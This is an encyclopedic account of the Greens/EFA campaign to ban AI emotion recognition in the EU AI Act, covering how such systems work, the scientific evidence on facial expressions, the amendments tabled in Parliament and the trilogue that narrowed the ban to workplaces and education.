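# The Greens/EFA push to ban emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

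## Emotion recognition and the first proposals to ban it

Emotion recognition systems use AI to infer what people feel or intend from their face, voice, body or behaviour. Companies market them to employers, schools, advertisers and public authorities. The European Union negotiated its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, between 2021 and 2024. During the negotiations, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament sought a near-total ban on emotion recognition, arguing that the systems lack a sound scientific basis and that their use violates fundamental rights. Parliament partly agreed in June 2023, voting to ban emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* procedure file. The final Act, adopted in 2024, bans it only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for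 medical and safety reasons.

### How the systems work

Emotion recognition proceeds in steps, as EPIC (2024), an American privacy organisation, explained in comments to the Dutch data protection authority. It begins with a sensor, such as a camera that films a face, a microphone that picks up speech, a wristband that measures the pulse, or a program that logs someone's typing rhythm.

Software then turns the recording into numbers, which engineers call features. For a face, these may be the positions of the brows, eyelids and corners of the mouth, and how far each has moved from rest. For a voice, they may be pitch, loudness, pace and the length of pauses. Many newer systems learn useful patterns directly from the pixels or the sound wave instead of using hand-picked measurements.

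A model links these numbers to an emotion. Developers train it on a large number of labelled recordings. Some labels name the emotion an actor was asked to pose, and others are words that annotators picked from a list after watching a clip. For lie detection, experimenters may instruct volunteers to lie and label those recordings "deceptive". Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as often as possible.

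The model gives each new recording a score for every label it has learned. Suppose a job applicant frowns at the screen and the scores are 0.60 for "angry", 0.30 for "neutral" and 0.10 for "sad". The recruiter may see the word "angry", or only a temperament rating that the software has calculated from it. The statistical methods vary widely. Among the studies that EPIC cites, one applies a Bayesian network (a model of how probabilities depend on one another) to partly covered faces, and another applies hidden Markov models, which track changes over time, to speech.

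No step in this process measures feelings directly. The model predicts the label that people gave to similar recordings, so high accuracy means that its predictions usually match the labels. The labels themselves may not match what the people in the recordings felt.

Emotion recognition also differs from facial recognition, which compares a face with a database to identify someone. An emotion recognition system can rate a stranger as "nervous" without identifying them. But both technologies can run on the same cameras, and the campaigns against them in Brussels soon overlapped.

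### The group and the procedure

Greens/EFA combines Green parties with the regionalist parties of the European Free Alliance, and in the 2019-2024 term it also included most of Parliament's Pirate members. It held roughly a tenth of the seats, so it could pass nothing without allies. Its negotiators on the AI Act were Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, according to *Sergey Lagodinsky*, a profile from the German Greens' foundation, the Heinrich Böll Stiftung. In February 2026 Lagodinsky was rapporteur for an opinion on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to amend the Act, according to the European Parliament's *Sergey LAGODINSKY* page. The Pirates Marcel Kolaja, from the Czech Republic, and Patrick Breyer, from Germany, also took part in the early push. Kolaja steered the AI Act through the Culture Committee, and Breyer campaigned against biometric surveillance.

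An EU law of this kind starts with a proposal from the European Commission, the Union's executive. Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, each work out a position on it. A lead committee prepares most of Parliament's position. Its rapporteur drafts a report, the other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to negotiate for them, and members table amendments. Other committees may send opinions. After a vote of the full Parliament, negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission meet in trilogues to agree on a final text, which Parliament and the Council must both adopt. The Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees led on the AI Act, with Brando Benifei of the Socialists and Democrats and Dragoş Tudorache of the liberal Renew group as rapporteurs. Its trilogues began in June 2023 and were still going on that October, according to the European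 Parliament (2023).

### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by risk. Article 5 listed prohibited practices. An annex listed high-risk systems, which companies could sell if they met requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Another article imposed transparency duties on certain systems, whatever their risk class.

Article 5 did not mention emotion recognition, but the Commission proposed high-risk status for polygraphs, similar devices and tools to "detect the emotional state of a natural person" when used by police or migration authorities. Parltrack, a public database of parliamentary documents, reproduces the recitals that explain this choice. Recitals are numbered passages in a law's preamble that guide its interpretation but are not binding by themselves. Under one recital, high-risk status would not make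 the use of such a tool lawful if data protection law or national law forbade it.

The Commission's wording, which the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2022) reprints, required users of an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it that it was operating. A parallel duty applied to biometric categorisation, the sorting of people by traits such as age or ethnic origin. Police were exempt from that duty when the law permitted them to use categorisation against crime, but they had no such exemption for emotion recognition.

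Under the 2021 proposal, a shop could have used emotion recognition on its customers after putting up a notice. An employer or school would have faced stricter duties only if the tool also fell into a high-risk category, such as recruitment or exam marking. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out that the proposal did not include the present law's ban on workplace use.

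The EU's data protection bodies objected within weeks. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In a joint opinion of 18 June 2021, they called for a ban on using AI to infer people's emotions, except for certain health and research purposes. The opinion did not bind the legislators, but it gave later advocates of a ban a respectable precedent, and Kolaja's first draft had the same two exceptions.

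Civil society groups made similar demands. Marda and Jakubowska, of the rights organisations ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, welcomed Parliament's growing support for a ban on public facial recognition but complained that emotion recognition remained "largely unaddressed". They wanted Europe to shut down the market for it. The rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, issued their draft report on 20 April (European Parliament, 2022). A joint statement published by AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy organisation, criticised the draft for leaving emotion recognition off the list of prohibited practices.

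### Kolaja's amendments and the Culture Committee

By then Kolaja, the Culture Committee's rapporteur, had already proposed a ban. European Pirates' *AI Act* (2022) reported that on 31 March 2022 he announced amendments to prohibit emotion recognition. The operative one, amendment 184 in Parltrack's *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2021/0106(COD)*, would have added the "placing on the market, putting into service or use of emotion recognition systems" to Article 5. This wording covered both the companies that sell the systems and the organisations that run them. It named no sector, so it would have applied to police, employers, schools and advertisers.

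Its exception covered use "strictly for the purposes" of points (h), (i) and (j) of Article 9(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 9 forbids processing especially sensitive data except in listed cases. Point (h) concerns health and social care, point (i) public health, and point (j) archiving, scientific or historical research and statistics. Kolaja had in mind, for example, research that might benefit people with autism, and wanted to stop anyone from reusing such systems for targeted advertising.

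The cross-reference was broader than the phrase "health and research" suggests. Point (h) also covers occupational medicine and the assessment of an employee's working capacity, so a company doctor might have relied on it to use emotion recognition on staff, although Kolaja's own example of misuse was a job interview. A recital he drafted to accompany the ban referred only to health and research. The main reason it gave for the ban was that people do not express emotions in one universal way.

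Kolaja also proposed banning AI systems that monitor minors for forbidden behaviour during tests. Schools use such software for remote exams, and it may or may not use emotion recognition.

The Culture Committee adopted its opinion on 15 June 2022 by 24 votes to none, with no abstentions. The opinion did not include the ban, and none of its amendments changed Article 5. A new passage in a recital treats systems that monitor students' "behaviour and emotion during tests" as high-risk. That wording comes from an amendment of 1 April whose signatories included Peter Pollák, a member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). The amendment appears in Parltrack's *42 Amendments of Peter POLLÁK related to 2021/0106(COD)*. The opinion would also tighten the duty to inform by requiring users of an emotion recognition system to tell people "in a timely, clear and intelligible manner" and to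 explain, where appropriate, how to appeal against its use on them.

The committee gave no reason for leaving out the ban, and the vote does not prove that members rejected it on its merits. In his introduction to the European Parliament opinion, Kolaja still announces changes to Article 5 on social scoring and facial recognition, but these are also missing from the final text, which he voted for.

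### The amendments in the lead committees

The larger contest was in the two lead committees, whose members debated some 3,000 amendments on 30 June 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. Van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky tabled theirs with two other Greens, Alexandra Geese of Germany and Alviina Alametsä of Finland. Their amendments are dated 13 June, two days before the Culture Committee's vote.

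They set out their position on emotion recognition in a new recital, 17b (amendment 444). It begins with a doubt, "Insofar as such systems could ever function as intended", and concludes that they "must be prohibited" because they endanger human dignity and freedom of expression. The ban again covers all sectors. The exceptions are narrower than Kolaja's. Under the recital, lawmakers could make exceptions for therapeutic tools and for assistive technologies for personal use, but not for research, statistics or public health. Even a therapeutic tool would need a proven scientific basis and clinical validity. Its developers would have to show that the affected groups had taken an active part in developing it, and it would have to respect the rights of everyone it was likely to affect, including people other than its user.

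In a companion recital on polygraphs and other supposed truth detectors, the four Greens said these tools had a history of abuse and miscarriages of justice, made worse in migration cases by false assumptions about culture. They concluded that no one could use the tools without violating the essence of fundamental rights. In other amendments, they called for a ban on systems that constantly monitor workers or students, with or without emotion recognition. They also wanted courts to refuse evidence from any prohibited practice, which would have kept police from using a banned system's results at trial.

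Kolaja signed eight of the Greens' lead-committee amendments, all on remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance. Parltrack does not list him among the signatories of the emotion recognition recital. His absence is not strong evidence of a disagreement, but members of the same group did propose two versions of the ban with different exceptions.

Róża Thun und Hohenstein, a Polish member of Renew, also tabled a ban as general as the one from Greens/EFA. It appears as amendment 1299 in Parltrack's *36 Amendments of Róża THUN UND HOHENSTEIN related to 2021/0106(COD)*. She placed it in Article 5, where it would be binding, and allowed an exception only for health purposes. Systems under that exception would count as high-risk and have to meet five conditions. Three of them (clinical validity, the participation of the groups concerned, and respect for everyone affected)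 match the Greens' recital so closely that the two texts probably share a source. The other two were clear warnings to buyers about the technology's limits, and an opinion from the EU's Health Security Committee and its Fundamental Rights Agency. Her exception was wider than the Greens' in one respect, because the health purpose did not have to be therapeutic or personal, so a hospital could use a system for diagnosis.

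Her Amendment 1311 went further, separately prohibiting police polygraphs and police tools for detecting emotional states, with no health exception. Amendment 1037, also hers, broadened the definition of an emotion recognition system to include the inference of "thoughts" and to cover "biometrics-based data" as well as biometric data. Adding biometrics-based data addressed a gap in the Commission's draft, which, like the GDPR, counted data as biometric only if it could identify a person. A pulse reading may reveal stress without identifying anyone, so a seller could have argued that a system using only pulse readings fell outside the definition, and therefore outside any ban.

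Few of these amendments were likely to get a separate vote. Negotiators merge rival amendments into compromise texts, and once a committee adopts a compromise, it no longer votes on the amendments that the compromise replaces. In the European Parliament's *Draft Voting List on the Draft Report* (2023), a single compromise on definitions would replace amendment 1037 and well over a hundred others. The amendments of 2022 therefore served mainly as opening positions. By 26 October 2022 the lead committees were discussing compromises, and the minutes of the European Parliament (2022) list van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky among the speakers.

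During this bargaining, ten members from several groups hosted a meeting in Parliament on biometric mass surveillance, which Breyer moderated. Negotiators from the Socialists and Democrats, Greens/EFA, Renew and The Left attended, along with 20 organisations from a coalition of 76. Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States* does not mention the EPP, Parliament's largest group, among the participants. Most speakers focused on facial recognition in public places, but some also wanted to ban emotion categorisation, polygraphs and behavioural analysis. Benifei promised to work for a complete ban in Parliament and warned that the Council took "a very different stance".

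Lagodinsky said that among Parliament's negotiators, Renew agreed that the Act needed a ban on mass surveillance, but not that it needed "a catalogue", meaning a list of practices to forbid. He called this "the new field of battle". The list mattered a great deal for emotion recognition, because a ban on surveillance of public places would not cover its use in job interviews, online exams or police interrogations unless lawmakers named emotion recognition separately.

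## The argument that emotion recognition is unsound and violates rights

When Kolaja announced his amendments in March 2022, he described a job interview in which the applicant tells the truth but finds the situation stressful, and the software reports a lie. In this example, which European Pirates published, the software correctly infers stress from the applicant's outward signs, but then wrongly infers lying from the stress. A better camera or more training data would not correct the second inference.

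### The group's premises

Greens/EFA never set out its case as a formal argument. The four premises below draw on Kolaja's statements, the Greens' draft recitals and Greens/EFA's *Protecting Privacy*, a campaign page from early 2024.

1. Outward signs do not reliably show what a person feels.
2. Expression varies with culture, person and situation, so some groups suffer more errors than others.
3. Judging people by such inferences harms privacy, dignity, non-discrimination, the right to a fair trial and freedom of assembly.
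4. Safeguards cannot repair these harms, so the law must forbid the practice.

Kolaja made most of the scientific argument. He said there is no single link between expressions and feelings, and that even massive data collection cannot capture every cultural difference. He expected the resulting errors to hurt people because of their skin colour, country of origin or disability.

The rights cited in this argument come mainly from the campaign page, which treats emotion recognition as one kind of biometric surveillance, alongside facial recognition. Some of these rights are therefore more relevant in some settings than in others. Freedom of assembly is at stake when police film a demonstration, but hardly in a job interview. The right to a fair trial matters most when police use what the page calls "questionable AI systems" to predict who is telling the truth. The appeal to dignity comes from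 the Greens' draft recitals. The group gave the least support for the claim that safeguards cannot help.

### Whether faces show feelings

Advocates of a ban rely heavily on *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues. The five psychologists and computer scientists examined research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Their review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*.

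Barrett and colleagues asked whether a facial expression could serve as a diagnostic marker of an emotion. It would have to be reliable, meaning that angry people usually scowl, and specific, meaning that people who scowl are usually angry and not, say, confused or concentrating. Both conditions would have to hold across cultures and situations. The evidence fell short on all three counts, although people do scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. Specificity matters most for an employer's software, which has to infer the feeling from the scowl.

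The review describes a link between expressions and inner states, but one that varies too much to support a diagnosis. Campaigners have overstated this result. Marda and Jakubowska wrote that the experts found no reliable relationship between the two, and EPIC concluded, "Put simply, it doesn't work."

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies that used the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks an expression down into numbered muscle movements. The average co-occurrence of an emotion with its full predicted expression was .13, rising to .23 when they added partial expressions and other coding systems. The average correlation between how strongly people reported an emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted expression was .30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably produce their predicted facial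 signals. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* similarly states that over 75% of spontaneous expressions of the six emotions depart from the textbook pattern.

A comment, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. It put the association at up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. The two sides disagree mostly about what counts as large. A correlation of .30 is respectable to a psychologist asking whether feelings and faces are connected at all. But it accounts for only about 9% of the variation (.30 squared), so a recruiter can learn little from it about one applicant.

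### How much culture matters

A worldwide study of videos poses a more serious challenge to the claim about culture. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) describes how researchers trained a neural network on clips that annotators had labelled, then ran it on six million public videos from 144 countries. Other software identified the context, such as a wedding or a fireworks display. For half of the videos, it used only the title and description, so the faces could not influence the classification. Sixteen expressions occurred in similar contexts around the world, and the 12 regions studied shared 70% of the links between expression and context.

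Culture therefore matters less than Kolaja suggested, although up to 30% of the pattern varied between regions. The study provides much less evidence about feelings, because nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt, and someone may smile at a practical joke out of politeness.

In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), Cowen, Brooks and colleagues asked participants to watch short, emotive videos, film their reactions by webcam and report their feelings, which produced 45,231 recordings. From one person's recording, a model could predict what the average viewer had felt with a correlation of only 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. When the researchers averaged the expressions of many viewers, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80. A film studio could therefore learn a good deal from the faces of a test audience, but an employer judging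 one person would have to rely on the much weaker individual predictions. Even the individual correlations may be inflated, because the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively. Cowen works at Hume AI, which sells software for analysing expressions.

The same experiment shows how errors can affect some groups more than others. A model fitted to American reactions had almost no success with Japanese ones (a correlation of 0.01). After the researchers adjusted for how strongly people in each country tend to move their faces, the correlation rose to 0.67. The movements had similar meanings, but many were weaker in Japan. The Japanese sample had only 61 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. A vendor could make the same adjustment, but its software would first have to know or guess each person's cultural background.

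Some unequal errors are not caused by differences in how people express emotion. EPIC cites research in which systems linked black people's faces to negative emotions more often than white people's, even when the expressions were identical. The likely cause is the training data or the labels, and developers can test for these errors and reduce them.

### What current models get right

Since these reviews, many multimodal models, which process images and often sound as well as text, have become able to label emotions without special training. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven of them on 2,500 portraits that four psychology experts had rated. It measured agreement on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On the five emotions that the experts agreed on most, agreement between two experts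 was 0.468, and agreement between a model and an individual expert averaged 0.553. Only one model beat the combined judgement of three experts. Across all 40 emotions, the experts' agreement with one another was 0.202.

An image generator made the portraits, so they don't show real people's feelings. A model can therefore do as well as an expert on this test without detecting any feelings. Hallmen and colleagues say that the ratings record how observers perceive an expression.

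Other tests against human labels give mixed results. In *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems*, average accuracy was about 74% on two easier sets of recordings and 36% on the hardest. The vision-language models tended to choose "happy" and often missed fear, disgust and anger. In *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, the best of three models did better than people on positive gestures (85% to 76%) but worse on negative ones (59% to 77%). In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to replace rare emotions, such as contempt, with common ones. These weaknesses matter for the uses that Greens/EFA feared most, because police and border guards mainly look for fear, anger and stress. Models released since then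 may do better.

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) measured the gap between listeners' labels of emotion in speech and speakers' own feelings. They trained a model on podcast clips that listeners had rated, then applied it to recordings of people speaking about themselves and other topics. The model's ratings of how calm or excited speakers were had an agreement of 0.48 with other listeners' ratings, where 1 is perfect, but 0.03 with the speakers' own.

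The listeners' ratings of excitement also showed no agreement with the speakers' own, so a model that imitated the listeners perfectly would have failed too, and more recordings labelled the same way would not help. Models did better at inferring whether a speaker felt good or bad, typically reaching about 0.3. The best results rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when a language model judged that the speaker was talking about something of great personal significance. Agreement was also higher for acted conversations, where the speakers rated their emotions after watching themselves on video. Feelings are thus partly detectable, and how well depends on what people are talking about and how researchers ask them about their feelings.

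Context can prevent some mistakes. Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, studied videos of people doing craft work with a robot's help. An older system often gave a negative reading where observers saw concentration or contentment. Google's Gemini 2.5 models wrote descriptions closer to those of the observers. But when the researchers made one of the models choose a single emotion from a list of seven, its lead over the older system on emotion was no longer statistically significant. A product that reduces a scene to a single label such as "angry" may therefore lose the newer model's main advantage.

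### iBorderCtrl and the base-rate problem

The European Union had itself funded research on a lie detector of the kind Kolaja described. The project, iBorderCtrl, was part of the Horizon 2020 research programme and appears to have ended in 2019. It explored having travellers make a video call before an international flight, according to Biometric Update, a trade news site. Software would then analyse their facial expressions for signs of deception.

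Like the job interview software, such a system can go wrong in two ways. It may misread a traveller's face, or it may correctly detect fear in someone who is afraid of flying, of officials or of being sent back. The US Department of Homeland Security had already tried a version without AI, training airport officers from 2007 to look for stress, fear and deception in passengers' behaviour. Marda and Jakubowska report that some of the officers thought the programme lacked scientific validity, and that government auditors called for cuts to its funding.

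Breyer asked the European Research Executive Agency, which managed iBorderCtrl's funding, for the project's documents, then sued the agency. Patrick Breyer's *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research* reports that he won the release of many of them at first instance, some partly redacted. He appealed to obtain more. DeBandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, explains that the appeal concerned access to the documents and whether an overriding public interest required their disclosure. The Court of Justice ruled against him on 7 September 2023. The case did not test whether the lie detector worked or was lawful, but it showed how hard it can be for outsiders, even a member of Parliament, to examine such a system when its developers can invoke commercial secrecy.

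Even a fairly accurate lie detector performs badly when few people lie. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 travellers are lying, and that a system judges 75% of liars and 75% of honest people correctly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Honest | 2,475 | 7,425 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,550 | 7,450 | 10,000 |

Only 75 of the 2,550 flagged travellers, or about 3%, are lying, because the quarter of honest travellers who are wrongly flagged far outnumber all the liars. For even half of the flagged travellers to be liars, the system would have to judge 99% of liars and 99% of honest travellers correctly.

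A border agency could reply that a flag triples the chance that a traveller is lying, from 1% to 3%, which may help officers decide whom to question. A false alarm is a nuisance if it leads to a few extra questions, but it could ruin someone's life if it leads to a refusal of entry. The calculation also applies only to rare things. If half of all job applicants lied in interviews, the same system would be correct for 75% of those it flagged, provided that it detected lying and not stress.

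### Objections to a ban

In *Is Mona Lisa Happy?*, an article written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, after Parliament's vote of June 2023, Castro accused the critics of contradicting themselves. He argued that they could not claim both that the technology does not work and that it violates privacy, because it cannot violate anyone's privacy unless it works.

EPIC argues in its comments that harm to privacy and autonomy does not depend on whether the product works. At least one supplier of "aggression detectors" to American schools used microphones that let administrators record, replay and keep pieces of conversation indefinitely. Those recordings would intrude on pupils even if the aggression score were random. A false score can also do harm itself, as it does to Kolaja's applicant. These harms weaken Castro's dilemma, and so does his own view that the technology "frequently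 works but has many limitations", because such a system reveals some people's feelings and misjudges others'. His criticism does apply to campaigners who claim both that the software can read minds and that it is a fraud.

Marda and Jakubowska disagree with those who expect better accuracy to remove the problem, writing that the systems "by definition, will never do what they claim to do". This claim is too strong, given how well some models predict feelings about personally important subjects. A future system that combined face, voice, words and context might do much better.

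An accurate system would disprove the premise that outward signs do not reliably show feelings, at least for the signs it used. It would also remove most of the complaint about unequal errors. The privacy objection would grow stronger, because an employer would learn something true that the applicant had chosen to hide. Police could no longer blame an innocent suspect because the software misread his face, but a suspect who stayed silent might still incriminate himself through his expression. Employers could also still discriminate, for example by rejecting everyone whose anxiety the software had correctly detected.

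The objections based on dignity and free expression depend even less on whether the technology is accurate. Job seekers feared having to display emotions that felt unnatural to please the software, according to the University of Michigan School of Information. Patrick Breyer argued at the meeting he moderated in Parliament that people who constantly feel watched cannot freely stand up for their rights. According to his account of the meeting, Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat, said she would reject biometric surveillance even if it made no errors. She was speaking about biometric surveillance in general, and Greens/EFA could defend its proposed ban on emotion recognition without going that far.

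A ban would also block some useful applications. Castro says emotion recognition could help blind people and the estimated 10% of the population who have difficulty identifying emotions. The exceptions that Greens/EFA members drafted for health or personal assistance would cover many of these uses, but not a shop assistant or a robot that adapts to an angry customer. In a trial by Hong and colleagues with 40 participants, a delivery robot made a deliberate mistake and then apologised. Participants preferred the robot when it adapted its apology to their apparent emotions. A general ban would keep such robots out of workplaces, and the group's drafts had no general exception for safety either.

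The evidence for safety tools is sometimes poor. EPIC describes an aggression detector sold to American schools that its developers had trained in a Dutch pub district. When ProPublica examined it in 2019, cheering, loud laughter and coughing set it off. But banning a safety tool that did work would be a real loss. Human judges are not a high standard either. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments with written text that language models and human annotators often misjudged what writers said they felt, and that the models did better than the humans in almost every comparison. If software makes fewer mistakes than a recruiter, its mistakes alone are a weak reason to forbid it. The case for a ban would then have to rest on the recording, the scale of the monitoring and the power of those who use the software.

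Castro would rely on oversight of the police and independent tests of the products. The tests would help, but many existing benchmarks compare a system's output with observers' labels. A regulator would have to demand comparisons with what people say they felt, and even those reports are imperfect. Individuals would still struggle to challenge a result because, as Marda and Jakubowska point out, they have no way to disprove a system's reading of their emotions. An applicant has no document that proves she was calm in the way a diploma proves she has a degree.

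Supporters of a ban disagree about what existing law achieves. EPIC argues that emotion recognition violates the GDPR, while an article in Tech Policy Press describes data protection law as of limited use against it. If EPIC is right, a ban would mainly make the law clearer and easier to enforce, rather than fill a gap in existing law as the article's view implies.

Consent is the weakest safeguard. EPIC notes that pupils usually cannot refuse monitoring or change schools to avoid it, and that job applicants often do not know that software has screened them. Workers, suspects and migrants are in a similar position, because those who want to monitor them also have power over their pay, liberty or right to enter. An adult who chooses an app to help her read other people's expressions can delete it, but the people she points it at may never have agreed.

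## From four banned areas to two

By spring 2023 the two lead committees had merged the rival amendments into a single text, but they disagreed about the bans almost to the end. Greens and socialists viewed the proposed bans more favourably than the EPP and parts of Renew did, according to Biometric Update's *EU pols divided on AI Act as deadline nears*. A ban on emotion recognition stayed in the text, which the committees adopted on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, the European Parliament announced. The full Parliament followed on 14 June, and its procedure file records 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions.

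### The text of June 2023

Amendment 226 added the ban as a new point in Article 5. It would have prohibited anyone from selling, putting into service or using an AI system meant "to infer emotions of a natural person" in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and educational institutions.

The European Parliament attached no exceptions to this point, although in the same article it exempted approved therapeutic uses from the bans on subliminal manipulation and biometric categorisation if the people exposed to them gave informed consent. Without a similar clause, a school therapist could not have used emotion recognition to help an autistic pupil. The only exemption available came from a general article that kept research and development outside the Act until a system reached the market, but it did not cover tests in real-world conditions.

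Shops, advertisers, insurers and entertainment companies could keep using the technology on their customers. Parliament defined law enforcement as work done by the authorities or on their behalf, so the ban did not cover a supermarket's own guards either. The general prohibition that Kolaja, the four Greens and Thun und Hohenstein had wanted in 2022 had thus failed in Parliament before the governments had any say.

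In recital 26c, Parliament justified the ban on scientific grounds, citing limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues had applied the same three criteria in their review of facial expressions. Parliament concluded that unreliable systems carry major risks of abuse, which "may especially arise" in the four areas. It did not explain why errors would matter less outside those areas, such as when an insurer relies on the system.

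Parliament also widened the definition of an emotion recognition system, much as Thun und Hohenstein had proposed, to include biometrics-based data and the inference of "thoughts" and "states of mind". But amendment 226 did not use the defined term. It referred only to systems that infer emotions, whatever data they use, so it could have covered software that looks for anger in an employee's emails. It also did not mention intentions, so the maker of a police lie detector might have argued that its product detected deception and not an emotion. That reading would have allowed one of the uses that Greens/EFA most wanted to stop.

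Another amendment would have banned exports by extending the Act to providers that sell prohibited systems or put them into service outside the Union, if the provider or distributor is located inside it. A European company could not then have sold emotion recognition to a foreign police force. Parliament argued that a practice unacceptable in Europe is equally unacceptable elsewhere.

### The debate and Breyer's amendment

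Emotion recognition took up little of the debate on the eve of the vote, recorded verbatim in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023). Van Sparrentak, speaking for Greens/EFA, listed it among the "unethical technologies" that Parliament wanted to ban, alongside software for recognising gender or sexuality and real-time facial recognition in public. Lagodinsky promised to shut out techniques that supposedly recognise whether Manfred Weber, the leader of the EPP group, is happy or cross. Kolaja, who had proposed a general ban the year before, spoke about exam monitoring and facial recognition instead.

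Members of other groups supported the ban just as briefly. Benifei mentioned emotion recognition "in some contexts" among the practices Parliament had added to the list. Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, a Finnish Social Democrat, asked whether anyone wanted it at their children's school or at the workplace, but did not mention police or borders. Nobody in the EPP defended the technology. The group's speakers wanted exceptions for real-time facial recognition, to find missing children and prevent terrorist attacks. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member, said that 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours of disappearing.

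Breyer used his speech to attack a related technology, software that monitors public places for unusual behaviour. In *Amendment 1*, Breyer, Daly and colleagues (2023) had proposed banning AI systems for "detecting, monitoring or analysing the behaviour" of people at a distance in publicly accessible spaces. More than 60 members signed it, from Greens/EFA, the Socialists and Democrats, Renew, The Left and no group. They called the systems "suspicion machines" that report countless law-abiding people and teach everyone to conform. A week before the vote, Breyer warned that France and Hamburg were about to introduce the technology.

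The amendment would have partly filled the gap that the four-area ban left. Parliament counted shops, stations and sports grounds as publicly accessible spaces, and facial expressions as signals of body and behaviour. A shop camera that rated customers' moods would therefore probably have been illegal. Neither van Sparrentak nor Lagodinsky signed it, possibly because both had negotiated the committees' compromise, which Lagodinsky told the EPP to respect during the debate.

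Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023) reports that Parliament rejected the amendment by 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions. It would have passed if 15 of its opponents had voted for it.

No comparable count exists for emotion recognition. Members voted separately on the committees' restrictions on facial recognition in recorded footage, but HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists no separate vote on amendment 226, and the ban passed as part of a package. This suggests that no group objected strongly enough to force a separate vote. Without one, nobody knows how many members would have defended the ban on its own.

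### The trilogue

The governments had settled their position on 6 December 2022. According to CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, they proposed no ban on emotion recognition and wanted to exempt police and migration authorities from some of the duties for high-risk systems. The trilogue opened on the evening of Parliament's vote, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. In July, civil society groups tried to reopen the question of scope by calling for a ban in all sectors, in an appeal Statewatch published as *EU civil society calls for rights to be prioritised*.

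The negotiators put off the dispute. The articles they prepared for confirmation after their 18 July meeting did not include Article 5, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2023). For the 24 October meeting, they took up the list of high-risk uses but postponed biometrics and law enforcement so they could discuss them with the prohibitions, according to another Council note. Emotion recognition became part of a wider negotiation over what police may do with AI. Tudorache named the Council's exemptions for law enforcement as one of three "major blocks" in the talks, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act exemptions, cut-outs and broad mandates top issues*.

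The narrower ban first appears in leaked Council documents. During the talks, Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues* reported that these documents contained an option to ban emotion recognition only in education and workplaces. Amnesty called this "a bizarre limitation" because it considers the technology a violation of dignity, equality and free expression in any setting.

The last round began on 6 December. Two days later, after 32 hours of talks, the prohibited practices were still unsettled, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023) puts the total at over 36 hours. Maximilian Henning, a journalist at the German site netzpolitik.org, published a text that the Council had presented during this round. In *The Member States’ Wish List*, Henning shows that the governments wanted to limit the ban to workplaces and education, and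 to class emotion recognition in general as high-risk. The Commission's separate entries for police and border authorities carried a note that the new general entry now covered them.

The same leaked text contains the exception for "medical or safety reasons", worded almost as it is in the final Act. The exception therefore entered the negotiations between mid-June and early December 2023. The leak does not show who first proposed it. Only the safety part went against the drafts that Greens/EFA members had tabled in 2022.

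| | Parliament, June 2023 | Leaked Council text, December 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas | Law enforcement, border management, workplaces, education | Workplaces, education | Workplaces, education |
| Acts | Sale, putting into service, use | Use | Sale, putting into service, use |
| Exceptions | None | Medical or safety reasons | Medical or safety reasons |
| Export of banned systems | Forbidden | Not addressed | No ban |

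Parliament gave up the export ban and two of the four areas where it wanted a ban, but the final ban binds the company that supplies a system as well as the employer or school that uses it. The Council's text would have bound only the employer or school.

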